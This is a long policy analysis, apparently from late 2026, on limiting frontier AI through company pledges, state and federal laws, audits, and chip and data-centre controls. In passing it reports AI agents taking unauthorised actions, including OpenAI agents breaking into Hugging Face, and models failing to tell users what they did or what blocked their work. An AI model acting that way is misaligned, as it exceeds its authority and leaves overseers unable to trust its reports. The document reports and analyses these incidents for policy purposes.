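1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A company can take only the first step alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules that tie further progress to safety. It still describes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

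Amodei also explained how he expects one careful company to influence the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. Altman matched the promise on evaluators almost immediately, but no rival has said it will match a delay in training.

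Anthropic slowed its own development in two ways. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

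By a rough calculation, a 14-day wait may slow research very little. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and lets researchers work 20% faster than the last one. During a 14-day wait they keep using the old model and lose 20% of 14 days, or 2.8 days of work. With a 90-day wait they would lose 18 days per model and stay a full generation behind. On these assumptions, Anthropic's rule barely slows its research, and its main benefit is to give people two weeks to examine a new model before it helps build the next. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer wait is too short. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

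### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had called the model state-of-the-art in science, cybersecurity and software engineering, so holding it back probably cost the company some sales.

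OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release but kept the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to train the same base further and build later GPT-6 models on it. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing Astra internally, the stage at which its agents had caused trouble.

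After a short gap, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's own announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. So one of the problems that kept 6.1 off the market seems to remain in some form, though OpenAI says that added instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce it.

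### When voluntary limits last

A company can most easily keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, and a delay hurts the leading developer less than its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and argued that the industry should not police itself. But self-interest does not explain everything. Anthropic postponed its next model in the same month that it first sold shares to the public, when it had good reason to avoid disappointing investors.

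Promises also last longer when they end only after set conditions are met. In the summer Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is a better design than a pause of a fixed number of days, although Anthropic wrote the criteria and could change them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

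Employees are probably the strongest enforcers of a voluntary limit, because companies compete hard for them. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a July statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Representative Whitesides. But employees cannot impose fines, and a researcher who resigns in protest can no longer see what the company is doing.

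A company's lobbying also helps show whether it means what it promises. Charlie Bullock, who had described Anthropic's leaked draft bill as pretty reasonable but too weak, was harsher after Amodei's second essay. He praised the essay but said that the only federal bill the company had promoted did none of the sensible things in the essay, and he predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. The company's position on the bills now before Congress should soon show whether he is right.

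### What the law already requires

Three laws show roughly what legislators have been willing to impose. The state figures in the table are for large frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
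| Minimum annual revenue | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No |
| Top fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Connecticut chose narrower measures, whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

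The reporting deadlines are less strict than they look because many incidents don't count. California's law treats the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they did it during a test of their hacking abilities. A company in the same position could plausibly argue that California's law did not require a report.

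SB 53 makes it harder to abandon a framework quietly. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still weaken the framework, and it can decide which promises go into the legally binding document. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the compliance document is less strict, the state can enforce only the lower standard.

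The state fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A company with half that revenue would take in about $137 million a day, so California's top fine for one violation equals roughly ten minutes of revenue. The EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

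Suppose that holding back a model for six weeks costs the same company 5% of its revenue during those weeks, or about $290 million. Neither a $1 million fine nor New York's higher fine for repeated violations would make it wait. These laws rely much more on publicity and on companies' wish to be seen as law-abiding, while the European fine is large enough to matter by itself if the Commission is willing to impose it.

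### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
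| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed in advance | Must meet government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

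None of them would override stronger state laws. That removes a large problem with the draft that FRONTIER grew out of. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

SAFE would cover more of a model's life cycle than the other proposals. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, and the government could require developers to limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. Officials could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

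Liability has the advantage that no official needs to foresee the harm, because the victims bring the case. It works badly for a catastrophe, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. SAFE's larger weakness is that most of the Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its provisions would take effect in July 2028.

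Some narrower bills have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is about 15% of daily revenue for the company in the earlier example, so if the model earned more than that, the company could profit from defying the order until a court stepped in. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it.

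Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review models for up to 60 days before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An understaffed agency would therefore block almost no releases, whereas under a licensing system like MONITOR's it might delay all of them, including the safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned of an earlier proposal that a release gate would constrain developers only as far as the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

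### Open weights and distillation

Even a well-staffed regulator can control only the models that pass through companies it can reach. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

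If a regulator bars an American company from selling a model because it helps people hack, criminals may be able to download something similar about half a year later. That delay is still useful because software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in the meantime. The gap is less relevant to the danger that a company loses control of its own most advanced agents, because that danger depends on the newest models.

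Distillation partly determines what happens to the gap if the leaders slow down. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building competitors this way, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

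Slowing the leading developers would also slow their followers if the followers learn mainly from the leaders' outputs, a process called distillation. But if followers could make most of the same progress alone, they will catch up, and the United States will lose its lead by limiting its own developers. Reuters reported in November that one US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to distil, so limits on release would slow followers more than limits on internal use would.

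Developers can check who their customers are, limit how many questions they ask and look for suspicious patterns. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but they also burden legitimate customers, and someone can evade them by spreading the questions across many accounts. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so any limit on publishing them has to apply before release. Such a limit would also take away tools that defenders use. Hugging Face, for example, relied on a Chinese open-weight model to contain OpenAI's agents.

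### Auditors who need permission

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make internal use visible. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and work for an authority that can order changes, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Mowshowitz says the developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

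An auditor that depends on the company can still be useful. METR published its finding about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which added to the case for restricting the company. But an auditor that expects to lose access or the fee after a harsh report has a reason to be gentle. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also doubts that testing is enough, because outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the open questions of who licenses the auditors and who pays them.

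Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A company that pays its own auditor and has only a few weeks to choose one will probably pick one it finds easy to work with.

Even an honest, independent auditor may be unable to certify that a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists do not know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so a process that approves models one at a time could approve unsafe ones. Audits would still be worth having because they can catch broken promises and poor security.

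### Objections from both directions

Exempting small developers, as California's law does, weakens the objection that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. The July version of FRONTIER likewise reserved its heavier duties for companies with large AI development budgets, measured over the previous 36 months, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026). A company just below a threshold would even gain from a pacing rule, because it could keep working at full speed while the leaders waited.

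Opponents also say that limits delay useful work. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, partly agrees. A six-week delay to a model that speeds up medical research could lead to deaths. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models while they wait, which reduces this harm but doesn't eliminate it. Clear rules may also interrupt useful work less than improvised ones like the June export controls.

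Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, is more optimistic. In a statement published by Representative Ted Lieu's office, he compared shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicted that developers with good controls would ship sooner and win more customers. He may be right, but if good controls reliably won customers, companies would need much less persuading to build them.

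Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar object that slowing down gradually is reckless. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. A ban avoids having to judge each model, but someone would still have to decide when a system counted as superintelligent and check that nobody was building one in secret.

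### How developers fare on the five tests

The main advantage of constraining frontier developers is that there are few of them. The United States has about five, so a regulator could put a team inside each one. Chinese developers add to the total, and American and European officials have little leverage over those that do not need Western customers.

Compliance is hard to check until a model is released. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has put a model on sale, but only people inside Anthropic can check whether it waited 14 days. The existing state laws are weakest before release, when much of the danger now arises. SAFE is the most serious attempt to cover that period.

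The availability of substitutes mainly weakens limits on misuse. A customer who loses access to a closed model can often switch to an open one that is several months behind. Limits on training and internal use are harder to avoid, because a company that wants to build the world's most capable model cannot easily replace its staff, its chips and its own best models.

Legislators themselves lose little by constraining developers, though they depend on the companies for tax revenue and a lead over China, and the government is also a customer.

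Whether a limit lasts depends mostly on who can change it. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, though California requires it to explain the change publicly within 30 days. Repealing a federal statute would take another act of Congress. To enforce such a statute during training, a regulator would also need evidence that did not come from the developer. The most promising source is the equipment, because a data centre full of chips is much harder to hide than research plans.

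## Can chips, cloud services and data centres be constrained?

A regulator can try to follow chips from the factory to the building where they run, but this is much easier at some points than at others.

### From lithography machine to rented chip

Making a chip begins with a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon. The most advanced machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which relies on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf for key parts. TSMC and a few other manufacturers use these machines to make processors designed by Nvidia, AMD and others. Assemblers build the processors and fast memory into servers, which they sell to data centres. Some AI developers run their own data centres, while others rent computing power from cloud companies, including smaller "neoclouds" that specialise in AI chips.

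The early steps in the AI chip supply chain are the hardest to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The last step, running the chips in data centres, is easy to see because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, which need a very large building and a great deal of electricity.

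Chips mostly go missing among intermediaries such as distributors, assemblers and small data centres. According to Tomás (2025) in *AI Infra Insights*, TSMC said in its 2025 annual report that it could not guarantee where its chips end up once intermediaries have them. In 2024, TSMC stopped some shipments after learning that its chips had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions, through a third party.

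### What a government can require

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales of the most powerful AI chips and some chipmaking tools to China. It then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers, and in December 2024 it added fast memory to the ban, as Freethink's *Governing AGI* recounts.

Smugglers get around licence requirements by lying about what they are shipping. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips out of the United States. According to prosecutors, its members relabelled the chips with a made-up brand, declared them as generic computer parts and helped stage sham inspections.

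A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A US rule from 2023 barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not clearly cover rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department now maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, although companies have built data centres to provide them.

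On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule that explicitly covers rentals. It relies on customer checks, which require suppliers to find out who will really use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China, or from another country under a US arms embargo, access to computing power above a set limit. That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

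A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't say, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips installed years ago if the data centre later starts renting them to a Chinese company.

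Location checks on the chips would test such promises. In one proposed method, a chip answers coded messages from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Barnett argues that the mechanism must always be on, resist tampering and disable the chip if it fails to prove its location.

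The chip industry's trade association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors. This weakens the industry's objection, though software that customers run on their own servers is probably easier to defeat than a mechanism built into the chip.

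A government can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required this for runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump rescinded the order in 2025. A second Biden rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). No one enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it.

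A data centre needs land, water and a connection to the power grid, and local officials can refuse permits for any of these or attach conditions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose how many processors they import and how much power they use.

### How many chips does it take?

An H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days, far too many to hide in an office building.

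The number falls over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The value of any limit on chips depends heavily on which end of that wide range is closer to the truth.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years | Time until 750 chips are enough |
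|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 540 | 9 | 11 months |

The last column uses the limit in the November rule. A Chinese company that stays just below it can't come close to a 10²⁶ run today, because 750 chips would perform only about 2% of the operations in 90 days. At tenfold progress, though, the same number of chips could match the result of today's 10²⁶ run by the middle of 2028. Even without that progress, a developer willing to train for a year instead of 90 days would need only about 7,900 chips for a 10²⁶ run.

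These figures are for a fixed ability, but the leading developers combine better algorithms with more chips, so the largest training runs will probably stay large and visible. Regulators concerned about the next advance in the most capable models can keep watching the biggest data centres. If they are concerned about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, this gives them only the time between the first developer reaching it and everyone else doing so.

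Lowering the computing threshold each year would offset improvements in algorithms for a while, but it would also subject more and more universities and small companies to the rules. Barnett expects limits on computing to become infeasible eventually if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. He concludes that a government that wanted to delay AI by more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and many supporters of export controls would oppose it.

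Distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites, creates another gap. The November rule counts linked data centres together if they share work. But each supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the arrangement, and the operator of one small site may not know what the others are doing. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, though a competent developer might disguise that traffic.

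Limits on training also do little about a model that already exists. It can run on a few processors, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. This may still need a large cluster, which a regulator could find. The regulator would then need a way to tell whether the cluster was being used for training or ordinary use, and Barnett says the mechanisms for this are at an early stage and not yet robust enough to withstand attack by a state.

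### The H200 decision

Political debate over chip controls has mostly been about who may sell to China. On 8 December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. AMD got the same terms for a similar chip. The same day, the Justice Department announced the smuggling case described above, whose contraband included H200s.

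The administration had a serious argument for allowing H200 sales to China. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and officials seem to have concluded that limited sales would slow China's efforts to build its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But the fee gave the government a share of the revenue from sales it was meant to restrict. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences by default and began judging applications case by case, the law firm Pillsbury reported.

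Nvidia also won in Congress. Republican Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia led a successful effort to strip it from the 2025 defence bill and, by Banks's account, spent $5 million lobbying against it. Olson would have expected a single company with that much at stake to win.

Companies then asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the department had approved 879,868 of them by May 2026, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). At the rate used earlier, the approved chips are enough for about 27 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was the largest of the buyers that Congress singled out. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) notes that the Pentagon had listed Tencent as linked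 to China's military since January 2025.

None of these chips had shipped by May, largely because Beijing didn't want them. In January, Chinese officials had told some technology companies to buy H200s only when "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) interpreted this as a choice to protect domestic chipmakers. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

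CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. The shortage appears to be real, since a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China by late October, about three times as much as a year earlier. For most of 2026, Chinese import policy kept H200s out of China more effectively than American export policy did.

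### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from Singapore. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023 as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. In June 2025 American agents inspected its premises with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

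The department nonetheless waited another 17 months to put Megaspeed on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents worked on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions.

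The delay ended after a scandal. On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang (no relation). Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board. China calls the spying allegation groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion.

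The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies on the day Huang returned. They were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Officials had known about the suspected diversion for about two years. The difference was greater public attention, which turned an obscure licensing matter into the kind of issue where Culpepper found that business loses much of its advantage.

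The November rule on rentals came out in the same weeks, but it was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department. It had effects almost at once. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The cancellation suggests that Moonshot expected to have to follow the rule.

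### Chip limits in the defence bill

Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose consent was needed. As of 4 December the final text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

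- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues described the ban in an updated draft as permanent, whereas Eastland later reported a minimum of 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad.
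- The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over exports of chipmaking tools to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies if necessary.

The scandal helped these bills, but they were under way before it. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January, despite White House opposition. All three measures were already moving into the defence bill by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's objections.

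So reformers had drafts ready, the public had an obvious culprit, and the strongest opponent had suddenly lost influence. Earlier crises led to binding limits under roughly these conditions, which bills on frontier models mostly lacked in the autumn. The Democrats' election victory probably helped too. Trump would also find a veto difficult because the same bill contains military spending he wants, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution observed in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

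The limits also cost Nvidia less than they used to. It has stopped shipping H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it still made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML has more to lose, since China accounts for about a fifth of its sales. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act extremely imprudent and insisted each country should decide its own export policy, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*. Negotiators softened one clause, so toolmakers will need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

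A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls defeat themselves. He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that chip controls will have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

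His satellite example is good, but the chips in Hong Kong weaken the comparison. When Washington allowed sales, Beijing blocked most of them to protect companies like Huawei, so further concessions might not have won back much of the market. The argument also applies better to chips than to chipmaking tools. A chip ban gives Chinese buyers a reason to turn to Huawei, but banning the tools makes it harder for Huawei to supply those buyers.

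### Votes against data centres

American voters have also restricted data centres, but for different reasons. In November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures against them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People who live near a data centre put up with the noise, worry about their water supply and electricity bills, and get few permanent jobs in return, so they can oppose it without being concerned about AI risk.

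On 9 November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of powering data centres. A House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Neither bill would restrict how the chips in data centres are used. Senators from both parties agreed quickly on electricity after failing to agree on frontier models, which suggests that monthly bills concern them more than the less familiar dangers of AI.

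A local ban on data centres mostly shifts construction elsewhere. If one county refuses, the company can apply in the next, or in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf. Enough refusals could still slow the growth of computing power, because every delay in finding a site or a grid connection leaves chips unused. But they might also lead developers to build many smaller sites or foreign ones, which would be harder for an American regulator to monitor.

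### Do these limits make AI safer?

Export controls don't restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the alarming incidents of 2026. Both are American and can buy as many chips as they can afford. The November rule even exempts companies with American headquarters from its new licence requirements for five high-risk countries, as long as they file monthly reports.

A larger American lead could still help indirectly, since Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while the company is ahead. If controls keep Chinese developers a year behind instead of three months, American developers have more time to be careful. They may not use it, though, and the chip bills don't require them to. Controls may also convince the Chinese government that it is in a race, which would make it less likely to accept limits of its own.

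Freethink's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that limits on hardware can serve geopolitical rivalry but that controlling AI itself this way would require far more draconian measures. That is probably right about existing controls, which establish who owns a chip and perhaps where it is. But stricter measures would need the same groundwork. A regulator can't check what a chip is computing until it knows where the chip is, and it can't require a cloud company to report a dangerous training run if the company doesn't know its customers. Congress is about to pay for some of this groundwork out of fear of China, and a later Congress could use it for safety.

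Local permits could serve a similar purpose, although few campaigners have asked for this. A state could require data centres to disclose how many processors they contain and to allow inspections as a condition of connecting to the grid. Malaysia similarly plans to require disclosure of imports and power use. These conditions would not reduce noise for residents, so support would have to come from other groups.

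### How infrastructure fares on the five tests

The answers differ so much along the supply chain that one verdict for the whole layer would be misleading.

| | Chipmaking tools | Chip sales and rentals | Local permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors? | Yes | Few sellers, many buyers | Few builders, many local authorities |
| Can anyone observe compliance? | Mostly; the machines are huge and need servicing | Location, with tracking; use, hardly at all | Yes |
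| Hard to replace? | Yes, probably for years | Partly; buyers can smuggle, rent, buy from Huawei or use better algorithms | No; another site will often do |
| Costs fall on someone else? | Yes, on Dutch and Japanese companies | Mostly, on Nvidia and Chinese buyers | Mostly, though a town gives up tax revenue |
| Hard to undo? | Only if the MATCH Act passes and allies cooperate | Not so far | A later vote can reverse it |

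Limits on chipmaking tools do best on these tests and get the least public attention. Limits on chip sales have so far failed the last test badly. Trump reversed the policy on the H200 with an announcement, and the Commerce Department declined to enforce the Biden rule of January 2025. A statute would be harder to reverse, but a ban that can lapse after 18 months could expire in mid-2028. At about that time, 750 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation training run if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

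The United States could require its own large data centres to report big training runs and let inspectors check them. This limit would do the most for safety, but it is missing from the table because nobody in Washington is close to adopting it. The sites are few, enormous and on American soil, so the practical obstacles are smaller than in Singapore or Hong Kong. However, the burden would fall on American companies and on a government that wants to stay ahead of China, while the chip bills are popular in large part because they restrict someone else.

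## Will national governments pass limits and accept them for themselves?

National governments can make developers, chipmakers and data centres follow rules, and only states can sign treaties. But governments also want AI for their own armies, police forces and intelligence services, and no higher authority can easily force governments to accept limits. A government may therefore be fairly willing to limit companies but much less willing to limit itself.

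### How a bill gets stuck in Congress

Limits on companies are already hard to get through Congress, partly because it divides its work among committees. The 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 covered research funding, cybersecurity and school lessons as well as safety rules for frontier models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If all eight had to approve it and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the bill would have about a 17% chance of getting through.

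The sponsors split the draft so that each part could go to a single committee. The science committee approved its part in July, but nothing had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. The split let the easier parts advance, but members who wanted the research money no longer had to accept the safety rules to get it.

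Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. A combined bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature.

### Washington against the states

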